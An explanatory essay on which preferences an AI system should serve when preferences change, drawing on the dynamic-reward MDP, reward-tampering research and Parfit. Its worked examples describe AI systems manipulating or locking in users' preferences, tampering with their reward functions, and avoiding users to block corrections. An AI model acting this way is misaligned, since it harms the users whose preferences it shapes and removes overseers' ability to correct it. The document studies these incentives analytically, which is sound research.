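# Which preferences should an AI system serve when preferences change? Current, later and averaged preferences compared as alignment objectives

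## What changes when a person's preferences can change

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want them to. Most of its methods train a system to meet one fixed standard of what a person wants, which designers write down or infer from the person's behaviour. But what people want changes, over minutes as well as decades, and a system that interacts with someone every day can cause part of the change. "Do what the person wants" could then mean serving the person's current preferences, their later preferences, or some average of the two.

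*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better. She tells it to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to disregard that instruction and order fast food. If the assistant refuses, it puts her earlier preference ahead of her current one, but if it places the order, it defeats the purpose of her original instruction.

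In a second version of the story, the developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. During training it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than urging her every week to eat well. It ignores her original wish and supports her bad diet, and she ends up truly satisfied, eating badly without guilt. At the start, Alice would have found this outcome horrifying. The assistant has helped create the preferences that earn it a high score, which is a worse problem than having to choose between two conflicting requests. As Carroll and colleagues note, the problem resembles combining different people's wishes, with the complication that the system's actions can change those wishes.

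### The standard model and its single reward function

Researchers usually describe a system that acts over time as solving a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states S (the situations the system may face), a set of actions A, and a transition function T(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. It also has a reward function R(s, a, s′), which attaches a number to each such step. In alignment work that number stands for how much the person favours what happened. A policy, written π, is the system's rule for choosing actions, and the horizon H is the number of steps over which the system adds up reward when it plans. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total:

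E_π [ R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H) ]

The symbol E_π denotes the average over chance outcomes when the system follows π.

The person's preferences can't change in this formula because R is the same function at every step. Ordering fast food in a given situation therefore earns the same reward on the first day and the thousandth. Unless the designer includes something about Alice's mind in the state, the model can represent her later request only as new evidence about what she wanted all along, or as a lapse.

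*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) distinguishes two ways in which alignment methods build in this assumption. Some methods take a particular set of values or desired behaviours as a static target. Others personalise by inferring a user's current preferences and using those as the target. A developer can repeat the inference as often as the user changes, but a new estimate of what Alice wants does not show whether the assistant made her want it, or give a reason to prefer the new estimate to the old one where the two conflict.

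*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence from several disciplines that preferences change. Large cross-national surveys show that values differ between generations, and that these differences are associated with economic security and stable institutions. Adolescents are especially sensitive to rewards and to their peers' opinions, while older adults give more weight to emotional balance and close relationships. People also often come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. An AI assistant that tips a hesitant user towards one option may therefore also change how the user rates that option afterwards.

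### A decision problem in which preferences move

To represent such changes, Carroll and colleagues define the dynamic-reward MDP, or DR-MDP. It has five parts, ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩:

- S is the set of world states, as before.
- Θ is the set of preference states. A preference state θ is everything about the person at a given time that fixes how they evaluate the system's actions.
- A is the set of actions.
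- T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t) is the probability of the next world state and the next preference state, given the present ones and the system's action.
- R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) is the reward function that belongs to θ. There is one for each θ in Θ.

This model differs from an ordinary MDP in two ways. Its transition function describes changes in the person's preferences as well as in the world, so an action can change what the person prefers. Each reward function also assigns a reward to every step, including steps that occur while the person is in a different preference state. For example, the model includes both what Alice, while health-conscious, wants the assistant to do next month when she is craving a burger and what she will want once the craving comes. Alice in these two states can be described as two "selves", which is shorthand for one person in different preference states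 and not a claim about personal identity.

Carroll and colleagues assume that the designer already knows every reward function and how preferences move between states, and they consider only preference states that some policy could bring about. They argue that assuming this knowledge strengthens their conclusions, because a difficulty that remains even with full knowledge cannot be due to ignorance. This argument is persuasive for the choice between preferences. However, their examples are small constructed cases, which show that an objective can go wrong but not how often it would with real users. Reward functions in the model also rate only actions and world states, so they cannot directly rate a change from one preference state to another. A person who does not want to become a certain kind of person can express this only through the reward they assign to the action that would cause the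 change.

In their simplest example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing at each step. Bob has two preference states, natural and influenced. The world has only one state, so the description can leave it out.

| | System does nothing | System shows the content |
|---|---|---|
| Reward according to natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Reward according to influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |
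| Bob's state at the next step | natural | influenced |

Each row of rewards applies whatever state Bob is in when the action occurs. Natural Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy content, even when he has become a conspiracy theorist, while influenced Bob wants the system always to show it, even when he has stopped being one. One exposure puts him in the influenced state, and one step without exposure returns him to the natural state.

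Over three steps, never showing the content gives a total reward of 30 by natural Bob's reward function and −300 by influenced Bob's. Showing it once gives −80 and −100, showing it twice gives −190 and 100, and showing it every time gives −300 and 300. Never showing the content is best for natural Bob and always showing it is best for influenced Bob, so no policy is best for both. Carroll and colleagues call a decision problem normatively ambiguous when no single policy is optimal for every reachable reward function.

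The definition compares values only within each reward function, so the conflict does not depend on whether the two Bobs score on a common scale. Multiplying all of influenced Bob's rewards by a thousand would not change the ambiguity.

Changing preferences need not produce such a conflict. If influenced Bob gave 20 to inaction and 10 to the content, his reward function would still differ from natural Bob's, but both would rank inaction first, so doing nothing would be optimal for both. The ambiguity in the original example therefore depends on the particular numbers, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge. They defend the numbers as plausible answers from someone asked to rate each possible action. A man who despises conspiracy theorists might well say that, if he had become one, he would want above all to be kept away from the material. The story also matters, since the same numbers can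 apply to an AI trainer that nudges a tired woman to exercise, where the influence looks far more welcome.

Where there is ambiguity, the designer has to define "best" by choosing a function U(ξ). The trajectory ξ is the complete record of one run, with every world state, preference state and action in order. U gives each trajectory a single score, and the optimal policy is the one with the highest expected score. The choice of U settles everything contentious about Alice and Bob, because it determines which of their reward functions count and at which steps.

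### Influence, and the baseline of doing nothing

To say that a system changed someone's preferences is to compare what happened with what would otherwise have happened. Carroll and colleagues take as their point of comparison the inaction policy, under which the system never intervenes. Let ξ^θ = (θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_{H−1}) be the sequence of preference states over a run. The inaction policy produces some probability distribution over such sequences, which they call the natural reward evolution. A policy influences the person's preferences if it produces a different distribution:

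P(ξ^θ | π) ≠ P(ξ^θ | π_noop)

where π_noop ("no operation") is the inaction policy.

If Bob starts in his natural state with a horizon of three, inaction gives the sequence natural, natural, natural. Showing him the content at every step gives natural, influenced, influenced, which counts as influence because it differs from the inaction sequence. If he starts in the influenced state, inaction lets him recover, giving influenced, natural, natural, while showing him the content at every step gives influenced, influenced, influenced. In that case the system has influenced his preferences even though they never change, because it has kept him in a state he would have left. This is called preference lock-in. Under the same definition, a system has not influenced a person whose tastes change completely but exactly as they would have changed without it.

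An objective creates an incentive to influence a person's preferences when every optimal policy for that objective influences them. If at least one optimal policy does not influence them, there is no incentive in this sense, because a designer could adopt that policy without lowering the score.

The definition does not depend on what the system aims at or represents internally. Carroll and colleagues describe an objective that rewards only randomness in the system's actions. Its optimal policy does not take anyone's preferences into account, but if random behaviour happens to shift them, the objective still creates an incentive to influence. Earlier work by Everitt and others used a narrower notion, the instrumental control incentive, which exists, roughly, when the system could obtain a different score if it could also set the course of preferences directly. By that standard, the random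 system's effect on people is only a side effect. The broader definition suits a designer who wants to know what will happen to users, because unintended effects can also do harm. However, it has no size threshold, so even a minute shift in probabilities counts, and it does not separate good influence from bad. A tutor who gives a pupil a love of geometry influences the pupil, and in educational and therapeutic systems such a change may be the system's purpose.

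The comparison also requires defining "doing nothing", which is hard for a deployed system. When Alice asks for fast food, doing nothing could mean that her assistant stays silent, or that it places the order without comment and leaves her choice unchanged. The baseline could also be a world in which Alice has no assistant and phones the restaurant herself. These baselines may lead to different preferences a month later, so the same behavior can count as influence relative to one baseline but not another. The problem is harder for a social media feed, because it has to put something at the top of the page.

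Researchers who study whether platforms amplify certain content have faced the same problem. According to Carroll and colleagues, the most common baseline in that field is a feed in reverse chronological order, but studies have also used other recommender systems, random recommendations and no platform at all. In their example of a site that can serve either clickbait or ordinary news, they treat serving the news as inaction because a ranking by upvotes would probably do so by default, and they describe this choice as somewhat arbitrary. Even after picking a baseline, a designer can only estimate what a particular user would now prefer if they had spent the last five years without the feed.

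Carroll and colleagues keep the inaction policy as a tool for theoretical analysis and add that designers should be even more careful about influence where the policy is especially hard to define. That is reasonable for a definition used to classify policies. The difficulty matters more for any objective that refers to the inaction policy, because the choice of baseline then helps determine what the system does.

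### Putting preferences into the state

Someone familiar with MDPs may object that the new formalism is unnecessary, because Alice's preferences are another fact about the world that can change, like the contents of her fridge. The designer can define an augmented state (s, θ), which contains the world state s and the preference state θ, and write one reward function over augmented states that stays fixed as her preferences change.

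The construction is sound, but the designer still has to choose the reward for each augmented state and action, and Bob's case allows several ways of doing so.

| Bob's state | Action | Scored by Bob's state at the time | Scored by natural Bob throughout | Scored by influenced Bob throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| natural | nothing | 10 | 10 | −100 |
| natural | content | −100 | −100 | 100 |
| influenced | nothing | −100 | 10 | −100 |
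| influenced | content | 100 | −100 | 100 |

Each of the last three columns is a legitimate fixed reward function over the augmented states, and nothing in those states gives a reason to choose one column over another. Under the second of these, it is optimal never to show Bob the content, and under the third it is optimal always to show it.

Filling in the first of the three is a substantive choice of objective, though many people would do it by default because it seems natural for the reward at a given moment to reflect the person's preferences at that moment. Carroll and colleagues point out that this choice is partly arbitrary even in its own terms, because a step begins in one preference state and may end in another, and the default ignores the second. That column also omits Natural Bob's judgement that it would be bad to feed him conspiracy theories once he had come to enjoy them. A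 person's opinion, while free of manipulation, about being happily manipulated later may be among the most important facts a designer could have. The DR-MDP keeps it by recording how the person, in each preference state, would rate every step.

A theorem in the same work shows that, for any choice of U(ξ), there is an ordinary MDP with the same optimal policies. Each state in this MDP contains the entire history up to that point, and the reward is zero at every step except the last, where it equals U(ξ) for the whole history. So once the designer has chosen an objective, a problem with changing preferences can always be rewritten as one with a fixed reward function. However, the theorem takes U as given, so it does not help the designer choose it.

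### Preference, belief, mood and appetite

Alice's request for fast food could have several explanations. She may have come to care less about her health. She may have heard, rightly or wrongly, that her doctor's diagnosis was mistaken. She may have had a bad day, or not have eaten since morning. In ordinary speech, only the first is a change of preference. In the second case, she wants good health as much as ever but has changed her mind about what it requires. In the others, her general outlook may be the same, with a bad mood or hunger temporarily determining what she asks for. The explanation affects what would help her, since accurate information might be enough if she is mistaken about the diagnosis, while a decent dinner might be enough if she is hungry.

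Carroll and colleagues think it reasonable that changes in beliefs, bodily urges and satiation should generally not count as changes in a person's reward function. If someone declines a second breakfast because they have just eaten the first, it is debatable whether their tastes have changed. Economists and philosophers have long disputed where to draw this line, and some separate fundamental preferences from derived ones, which depend on beliefs about how to satisfy the fundamental ones. The DR-MDP does not require drawing this line, because it defines the person's reward function in state θ as whatever the best available learning method would infer from that person in that state. A preference state is therefore broader than a preference in the everyday sense, and may include beliefs and emotions.

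The reason for this breadth lies in how learning methods work. They observe choices or ratings and look for a reward function that would account for them. The usual assumption, known as Boltzmann rationality, is that people choose better options more often, without being perfectly consistent. For two options a and b,

P(the person chooses a) = exp(R(a)) / (exp(R(a)) + exp(R(b)))

If Alice picks fast food over salad on three evenings out of four, this formula assigns fast food a reward about 1.1 higher than salad (the natural logarithm of 3). The difference is the same whether her choices came from her values, a false belief or hunger, because R is the only term in the formula that can account for them. Carroll and colleagues collect examples of the resulting errors, such as inferring that a weak chess player is trying to lose or that people who click on clickbait prefer it.

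Psychological research suggests that the mixture comes partly from how people's preferences work, and not only from a defect in the formula. Kanwal and Tran report that hunger and arousal reliably change how impatient people are and how they judge risk, and economists have built models in which the value of an outcome depends on such conditions. Kanwal and Tran also describe preferences as layered, with immediate wants existing alongside practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. On this account, Alice may hold both of her preferences at once, and her fast-food request may show that an urge is stronger that evening while her commitment to her health persists. A single reward function for each moment combines these layers into one set of numbers and loses the distinction between them. Measurement adds further distortion, because people often form a preference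 in response to the question. For example, they favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. A change in the learned reward function may therefore reflect only a change in how someone asked the question.

Better learning methods might in principle remove this apparent preference change and reveal one stable "true" reward function, but Carroll and colleagues doubt it. They cite results, including one by Armstrong and Mindermann, showing that a person's preferences cannot in general be separated from their biases using behaviour alone. Developers would instead need feedback from people who are fully informed and free of bias, and nobody can create those conditions. Some apparent preference change will therefore probably remain in any reward function that developers can learn, whether or not a stable one exists.

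Separating belief from preference does not remove the need for judgement either. If a designer records Alice's beliefs as part of the world state, the objective must still ensure that the system cannot raise its score by giving her false ones. One way is to score every step as she would under correct beliefs, which requires somebody to decide which beliefs are correct. That decision can matter a great deal in Bob's case, because conspiracy theories are largely claims about facts. If influenced Bob's score of 100 rests entirely on believing them, scoring under correct beliefs would discard it, and the conflict with natural Bob might disappear. If he has also come to like the material and the company of others who enjoy it, correcting the facts would leave part of the conflict in place. Bob's story is a less pure example of preference change than it appears from the table of numbers. The numbers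 still fit any case in which two preference states disagree in this way, including cases with no factual error.

### The objectives

The main candidates for U(ξ), together with one rule for accepting policies, differ in whose reward functions they use and when:

- *Initial reward* scores the whole future by the preferences the person holds at the start.
- *Real-time reward* scores each step by the preferences the person holds at that step and adds up the scores; variants plan only one step ahead, or admit only policies that exert no influence.
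- *Final reward* scores the whole course of events by the preferences the person holds at its end.
- A *fixed-weight average* combines the scores of a set of preference states, using weights that the system's actions cannot alter.
- A *realised-self average* combines the scores of the preference states that actually occur, so that the system's actions alter which states count.
- *Natural shifts reward* scores each step by the preferences the person would have had by then without the system.
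- *Privileged reward* scores everything by one preference state that the designer treats as authoritative, such as an idealised one.
- *ParetoUD* accepts a policy only if no reachable preference state rates it below inaction, and only if no other such policy is better for some states and worse for none.

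## Acting on the preferences a person has now

Serving what Alice wants "now" can mean two things. Her assistant could learn her preferences on the day she starts using it and keep serving those, or it could reassess her preferences each time it acts. The two approaches lead to the same actions until her preferences change. When she asks for the fast food she had told it to refuse, an assistant that serves her original preferences refuses, and one that reassesses them places the order.

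### A fixed standard and an updated one

The fixed standard is initial reward. It gives a trajectory ξ the score

U_IR(ξ) = R_{θ₀}(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_{θ₀}(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R_{θ₀}(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H)

where θ₀ is the person's preference state at the start. Every term uses θ₀, so the person's later preferences appear nowhere in the score.

The updated standard, which Carroll and colleagues discuss as re-planning, has no single score for the whole run. At each time t the system takes the person's preference state θ_t and looks for the plan with the highest value of

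E [ R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) + … + R_{θ_t}(s_{t+H−1}, a_{t+H−1}, s_{t+H}) ]

The system carries out only the first action of that plan, then observes the person again and makes a new plan. H now measures how far ahead the system looks, and the run may last much longer. With H = 1, the system looks no further than the next step. The reward function stays the same within each plan but may change between plans. The system therefore always plans as if the person's present preferences were the standard for the whole future, but drops that standard as soon as those preferences change.

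For Bob, the two objectives often lead to the same choice. If he starts in the natural state, both favour inaction (30 over three steps, against −300 for constant conspiracy content). If he starts in the influenced state, both favour constant conspiracy content, which locks him into that state.

The objectives give different results when something other than the system changes Bob's preferences, such as a friend sending him a conspiracy video or a chance event returning him to his natural state.

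| What happens to Bob | Initial reward | Re-planning |
|---|---|---|
| He starts natural, and the friend's video influences him | The system keeps doing nothing, and he recovers | The system shows him content from then on, and he stays influenced |
| He starts influenced, and a chance event restores his natural state | The system shows him content and makes him influenced again | The system does nothing, and he stays natural |

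Carroll and colleagues use the second row to criticise initial reward, since the system overrides what Bob now wants in order to restore a preference he no longer has. The first row is an equally serious problem for re-planning, because a single video from somebody else is enough to change what Bob wants and therefore what the system pursues. Under initial reward, how well the system treats Bob depends on the state he was in when it first learned his preferences, while under re-planning it depends on whatever last happened to him.

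### Lock-in

An assistant scored on Alice's later preferences can raise its score by making her easier to satisfy. The argument for a fixed standard is that if her later preferences don't count toward the score, the assistant can't raise it by changing them. This argument is correct but incomplete.

However, the score also gives the system no reason to leave her preferences alone. The system will change them, or keep them from changing, whenever that is part of the best plan or a side effect of it.

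Influenced Bob remains influenced as a by-product of serving his current preferences, because the content he rates most highly is also what keeps him influenced. In a less exotic case from Carroll and colleagues, a therapy chatbot learns the preferences of a user, Charlie, at the outset and then trains on simulated conversations to maximise reward by those preferences. If Charlie initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot is likely to encourage them, even if he would have come to question them later.

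Lock-in can also be a step in the plan, because people act on their preferences. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Overcooked, a game in which a human and a robot cook soup together and deliver it. The human's liking for the two jobs depends on a number θ between 0 and 1:

reward = change in score + θ for each onion put in a pot + (1 − θ) for each plate delivered

Doing a job makes the player like it more. Each onion moves θ halfway towards 1, and each plate moves it halfway towards 0. Suppose a player starts with θ = 0, caring only about the score and about plates, and wanders into a far corner of the kitchen. On the way back he could drop an onion in a pot with almost no extra effort, which would help the score. But that would move θ to ½, and he would then prefer to handle more onions and fewer plates, which is a loss when measured at θ = 0. A robot that maximises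 initial reward therefore has reason to stand between him and the onion. The change in θ affects the robot's objective only through what the player does next.

Carroll and colleagues doubt that relearning the person's preferences every few months, which amounts to re-planning at long intervals, is a sufficient remedy. A person whose preferences are locked in may state the same preference again, as Bob would after being influenced, and the system would then keep its old target. Another proposed remedy scores each step by the preferences the person would have developed by then without the system.

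Lock-in can be useful. Alice wants a small amount of it when she asks her assistant to hold her to a diet, as does someone who asks for help to stay away from gambling. The complaint against initial reward is that it protects every starting preference in this way, including those the person formed carelessly or would be glad to lose. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* also draws on the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argues that some experiences change both what people know and who they are. A system that anchors people to their present values may keep them from having such experiences, and they would have no way of knowing what they had missed.

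### Influence away from the preferences being served

Optimizing initial reward can also lead a system to destroy the preferences it serves. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. Without help, he does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him, but he would hate the life of a poet once he took it up.

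The example has two world states (Derek is a poet or he isn't) and two preference states (ambitious and unhappy). Derek starts out ambitious and not writing. His initial reward function favours being a poet, so the best policy under initial reward is to encourage him and to keep encouraging him once he has started. By then, each step he spends as a poet is worth −10 to him. Ten steps come to −100, none of which counts in the system's score. The policy would be the same at −1,000 a step, so under initial reward there is no limit to how bad the outcome can be by the person's later preferences.

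A second example has a simpler mechanism, though Carroll and colleagues concede that it is less plausible. A man wants to drink two units of water a day, but he always drinks one less than he aims for, which gives him a daily reward of −1. His assistant can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three. He then drinks the two units he originally wanted, but is no longer satisfied with that amount. This scores 0 under his original reward function and −5 under his new one, which includes the larger target and more anxiety. Over ten days in the new state, the assistant, using the original function, counts a total of 0, compared with −10 if it had done nothing. The man would count −50.

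In both examples, the system gains nothing from the change in preferences itself. In the poet's case, the change is a side effect. Some designs for safe agents assume that such side effects are usually milder than deliberate manipulation. Farquhar and others have formalised this assumption as a property called stability, but Carroll and colleagues report, based on their own simulated recommender system, that a realistic setting may lack it.

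The assistant wrongs Derek less clearly than it wrongs Bob. Derek wanted to be a poet knowing that it might not make him happy, and a good friend might well have urged him to try. But he had not agreed to be kept pursuing poetry after he stopped wanting to be a poet. Carroll and colleagues object in particular to his being constantly dissatisfied for the sake of a goal he no longer has.

A system that re-plans avoids the worst of this, since it encourages Derek while he is ambitious and stops when he becomes unhappy. But it still leads him into a life he will dislike, because its initial plan uses only the ambitious Derek's reward function. If he gave up poetry and his old ambition returned, the system would encourage him again, and he might alternate between the two lives indefinitely.

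### Agents that foresee a change of standard

A system that re-plans as preferences change will later act on a standard it does not hold now. Its current plan may or may not take this into account, and the difference matters. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) analyses an agent whose reward function can change. The agent learns by trial and error to maximise the output of its reward function, which is a program in the same world as the agent. A capable agent might edit this program, or avoid the people who would correct the program.

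The running example is a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want only diamonds there. Two tiles hold the values that the reward program gives to a rock and a diamond, each either −1 or +1, and the agent flips a value by stepping on its tile. If the agent walks past the user, both values are set to the intended ones. At the start, the program wrongly rewards rocks. An ordinary agent, which maximises whatever reward the program will output at each step, does best by setting both values to +1 and pushing all the rocks and diamonds into the goal area.

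Current-reward-function optimisation removes this motive. Let S_t be the state at time t and Θ_t the reward function in force at that time. An ordinary agent planning at time k maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t) over future steps. An agent using current-reward-function optimisation instead maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k), so it evaluates every future state with the reward function in force at time k. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this in 2007 for programs that can rewrite any part of their own code.

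To find out which motives remain, Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams. These are networks of arrows that connect an agent's decisions to their effects and the effects to its rewards. An agent can have a reason to influence some variable only if a chain of arrows runs from one of its decisions, through that variable, to a reward it is trying to maximise. If there is no such chain, there is no such reason. If there is one, a reason is possible but not certain. For the ordinary agent, the relevant chain is short:

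A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂

The first action A₁ affects the next reward function Θ₂, which determines the reward R₂. When the agent scores everything by its current reward function Θ₁, Θ₂ no longer directly affects R₂. But Θ₂ may still matter, because it will govern the agent's next action.

**An agent that foresees this** has the following diagram, where Θ₁ scores the final reward:

A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃

If the reward function were different at the second step, the agent would choose a different second action and reach a third state that the present function rates lower. The agent can prevent this by keeping Θ₂ the same as Θ₁. On the grid, it leaves the value tiles alone, but it also avoids the user, because the user would correct the reward function.

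**An agent that disregards the change** plans as though it will choose the second action by its present reward function:

A₁ → S₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃

Θ₂ is not on this path or any other path to a reward, so the agent has no reason to alter the tiles or avoid the user. Its prediction of its own behaviour is false whenever the reward function changes, and this false prediction removes its motive to resist correction.

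Carroll and colleagues describe their re-planning formula as essentially identical to this second design. We can use Bob's numbers to see what the difference would mean for a person. Suppose that natural Bob expects a visit from a friend who will turn him into a conspiracy theorist after the first step. The system can do nothing, or it can prevent the visit, which keeps Bob natural but which natural Bob rates at −20. The horizon is three steps, and all the totals below use natural Bob's reward function.

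| System | What it does about the visit | Total it expects | Total that results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | allows it | 30 | 30 |
| Re-planning, disregards the change | allows it | 30 | −190 |
| Re-planning, foresees the change | prevents it | 0 | 0 |

The system that optimizes initial reward allows the visit and then does nothing, so Bob soon recovers. The system that disregards the change plans to do the same, but after the visit it consults influenced Bob and shows him the content twice, for a total of 10 − 100 − 100 = −190. The system that foresees the change predicts that it would do this too, so it accepts a penalty of 20 at the first step to keep the friend away.

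Stopping the visit in this story protects Bob's current preferences, which may look sensible. A system serving influenced Bob would have the same kind of reason to keep away a friend who could talk him out of his beliefs. A system that foresees changes to its reward function can block legitimate corrections as well as accidents. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the designs depends on whether guarding the reward function against accidents matters more than letting the user change it.

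An agent that disregards the change stays open to correction, but its plans are inconsistent over time. It may spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area and then, after a correction, push them out again to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues also warn that it may put itself in a position where it can't achieve a new objective, because it never prepares for one. Such an assistant might commit all of Alice's savings to a new kitchen a week before she decides that she would rather travel. The agent that foresees a change plans consistently, but it tries to prevent the change.

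Designers may build an agent that accounts for later preference changes, or one that disregards them, without choosing to. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some versions of the learning algorithm SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent actually takes, naturally account for these changes. Q-learning, which assumes the agent will take the best available action at every later step, may naturally disregard them.

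These results depend on assumptions that suit a program better than a person. One is that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. Everitt and colleagues note that this can fail, for example because an agent might change its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate. Another is that the reward depends only on the state of the world, not on which reward function is in force at the time. For the agent with foresight, the analysis also assumes that changes to the reward function carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might change the function just to see how the user reacts.

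A person's preferences are not private, because she acts on them. Alice acts on hers whatever her assistant does. This adds an arrow from Θ₂ to S₃, which creates the chain A₁ → Θ₂ → S₃ → R₃ even for an agent that disregards changes in its own standard. The robot that blocks the onion is an example. So the proof that such an agent has no reason to interfere with its reward function does not apply to an assistant whose reward function is a model of its user's preferences, unless the user's behaviour makes no difference to the score. Derek's case does not need the extra arrow, because encouragement changes his career and his preferences together.

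### Agents that can rewrite their own utility function

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and others, 2016) posed the problem for agents that can replace their own utility function, the rule by which they value outcomes. Whether they replace it depends on how they evaluate the future after the replacement.

Suppose an agent values each diamond at 1 and can collect one diamond per step for ten steps. It can also, without penalty, adopt a new utility function that assigns 2 to every step whatever happens. After that change, it would have no reason to collect anything.

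| How the agent evaluates the future | Value of keeping its function | Value of replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| By the function it will have then | 10 | 20 |
| By its current function, foreseeing its later behaviour | 10 | 0 |
| By its current function, disregarding the effect on its behaviour | 10 | 10 |

An agent that collects diamonds and evaluates outcomes by its future utility function will replace its current one, since it can always choose one that is easier to satisfy. An agent that uses its current function and foresees the consequences will refuse, because its successor would not collect the diamonds. An agent that disregards how the replacement would change its behavior is indifferent. It expects to keep collecting diamonds either way, so it might replace its function by accident, for instance if the change came with another action it had reason to take.

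The 2016 paper concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless only when an agent both anticipates the consequences and judges them by its current utility function. In the later work on reward tampering, an agent with this design avoids the user. The two findings are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about whether the current function is right. Guarding that function is safe if it is right, but when it may be wrong, as it is on the grid where the designers' program mistakenly rewards rocks, the same agent protects the mistake. A person's preferences when they install an assistant are seldom so well considered that nobody, including that person, should be able to revise them.

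### The present-aim theory

Philosophers have discussed a similar question about people acting on their own behalf. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit examined the present-aim theory, on which a person has most reason to do what will best achieve their current aims. Their later aims count only to the extent that they care about those aims now. On the rival self-interest theory, a person has most reason to do what will be best for them over their whole life, even if this conflicts with what they want now.

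Carroll and colleagues regard the present-aim theory as broadly equivalent to initial reward, possibly combined with re-planning. Re-planning is the closer match, because under the present-aim theory Alice should act on Monday's aims on Monday and on Friday's aims on Friday. Under initial reward without re-planning, her assistant would still enforce Monday's aims on Friday.

Parfit's best argument for taking the theory seriously compares differences between times with differences between people. Defenders of self-interest say that Alice can be rational without giving weight to a stranger's aims, because those aims are not hers. Yet they insist that she give full weight to the aims she will have in twenty years, which are not hers now either. If the force of a reason can depend on who has the aim, it is hard to see why it could not also depend on when they have it. Parfit also argued in 1982,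 as Carroll and colleagues summarise, that nobody can in practice assess a life from outside time, because every assessment is made at a particular moment. Any instruction for an assistant to respect Alice's future wishes must therefore come from somebody in the present, whether Alice or a designer.

The main objection is that the theory permits gross imprudence. A young woman who cares nothing for her old age would have no reason to save for it, even if she knew that she would one day need the money and regret having spent it. Someone indifferent to a severe pain due next month would likewise have no reason to avoid it. Parfit thought this objection damaged the simple version of the theory. He preferred a critical version in which some aims are irrational and others, which could include concern for one's future, may be rationally required. This version meets the objection, but it no longer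 simply defers to what the person wants. Somebody has to decide which aims are acceptable, and a designer who builds those judgements into an assistant has gone some way towards privileged reward.

The theory also offers less support to an assistant than to a person. A woman who acts on her present aims keeps control of her life, and when her aims change she can act on the new ones. An assistant that optimizes her initial reward takes that control away. One that re-plans when her aims change gives it back, but in the theory's simple version, how an aim arose does not matter, so Influenced Bob's aims count as his present aims even though his assistant gave them to him.

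### Anchored assistants and social norms

Lock-in may affect more than the individual user. The term comes from discussions of whole societies, in which writers such as Toby Ord and William MacAskill worried that advanced AI might permanently fix a civilisation's values. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a Google DeepMind paper, argues that ordinary personal assistants could cause a milder form of lock-in if each keeps drawing its user back towards their past values.

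The argument uses a mathematical model with three moving quantities. E stands for the values best suited to current social conditions, V for the values a user holds, and M for the assistant's estimate of those values. In the simplest version, with one user and one assistant, they change as follows:

- rate of change of V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)
- rate of change of M = λ(V − M)

The user learns from social conditions at a rate w. The assistant estimates the user's values, updates that estimate at a rate λ, and pulls the user towards it with strength α. Because the estimate is a running average of the user's past values, the assistant always pulls the user towards those past values.

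If social conditions drift at a constant speed v, the user eventually trails them by a fixed distance:

lag = v × (α + λ) / (λw)

The paper's simulations use default settings of α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05. With these settings, the user lags by the distance that norms travel in 40 steps, compared with 20 steps without the assistant's influence. Changing how fast the assistant updates also lets the model represent something like the two objectives at the start of this comparison.

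| Update rate λ | User's lag, in steps of drift |
|---|---|
| No influence from the assistant | 20 |
| 1 (close to re-planning) | 22 |
| 0.1 (the default) | 40 |
| 0.01 | 220 |
| 0 (initial preferences only) | grows without limit |

In the last row, the user's values change only a third as fast as the norms, because the assistant's pull towards the starting point is twice as strong as the user's own learning.

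The user may not notice. The distance between V and M settles at v/λ, which does not depend on α, so the assistant looks no more out of date when the influence is strong than when it is weak. At the default settings and the simulations' usual drift of 0.002 a step, this distance is only 0.02, and the model's formula predicts that people rely on the assistant more than 99 per cent of the time. The paper calls this a trust trap, in which the user and the assistant agree with each other while both fall behind.

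Simulations with larger populations gave similar results for sudden changes. After an extreme shift in norms, a population with weak assistant influence (α = 0.1) recovered quickly, whereas one with strong influence (α = 0.5) stayed badly adapted and kept using its assistants heavily. Recovery was slowest when strong influence coincided with slow updating. Users also moved towards the average values of their neighbours, so people held back by their assistants could slow the people around them.

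The paper recommends assistants that adapt over time. Its model shows how many small anchors could add up to a social effect, but much of the conclusion follows from how the model is built. The parameter α is defined as a pull towards the past, so a larger α necessarily increases the lag when conditions change. Whether real assistants exert such a pull is an empirical question. The paper cites experiments in which AI systems changed people's opinions, including one in which short conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, with effects lasting at least two months. But those systems were arguing for a position, and none of the experiments measured a pull towards the user's own earlier views.

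The model also assumes that the new norms are the best ones to hold, so any delay in adopting them counts as a loss. The paper acknowledges that resisting some changes in society may be morally necessary. If a population's norms were shifting towards cruelty, assistants anchored to its members' earlier values would slow that shift too, while an assistant that updated quickly would adopt the crueler norms along with its user.

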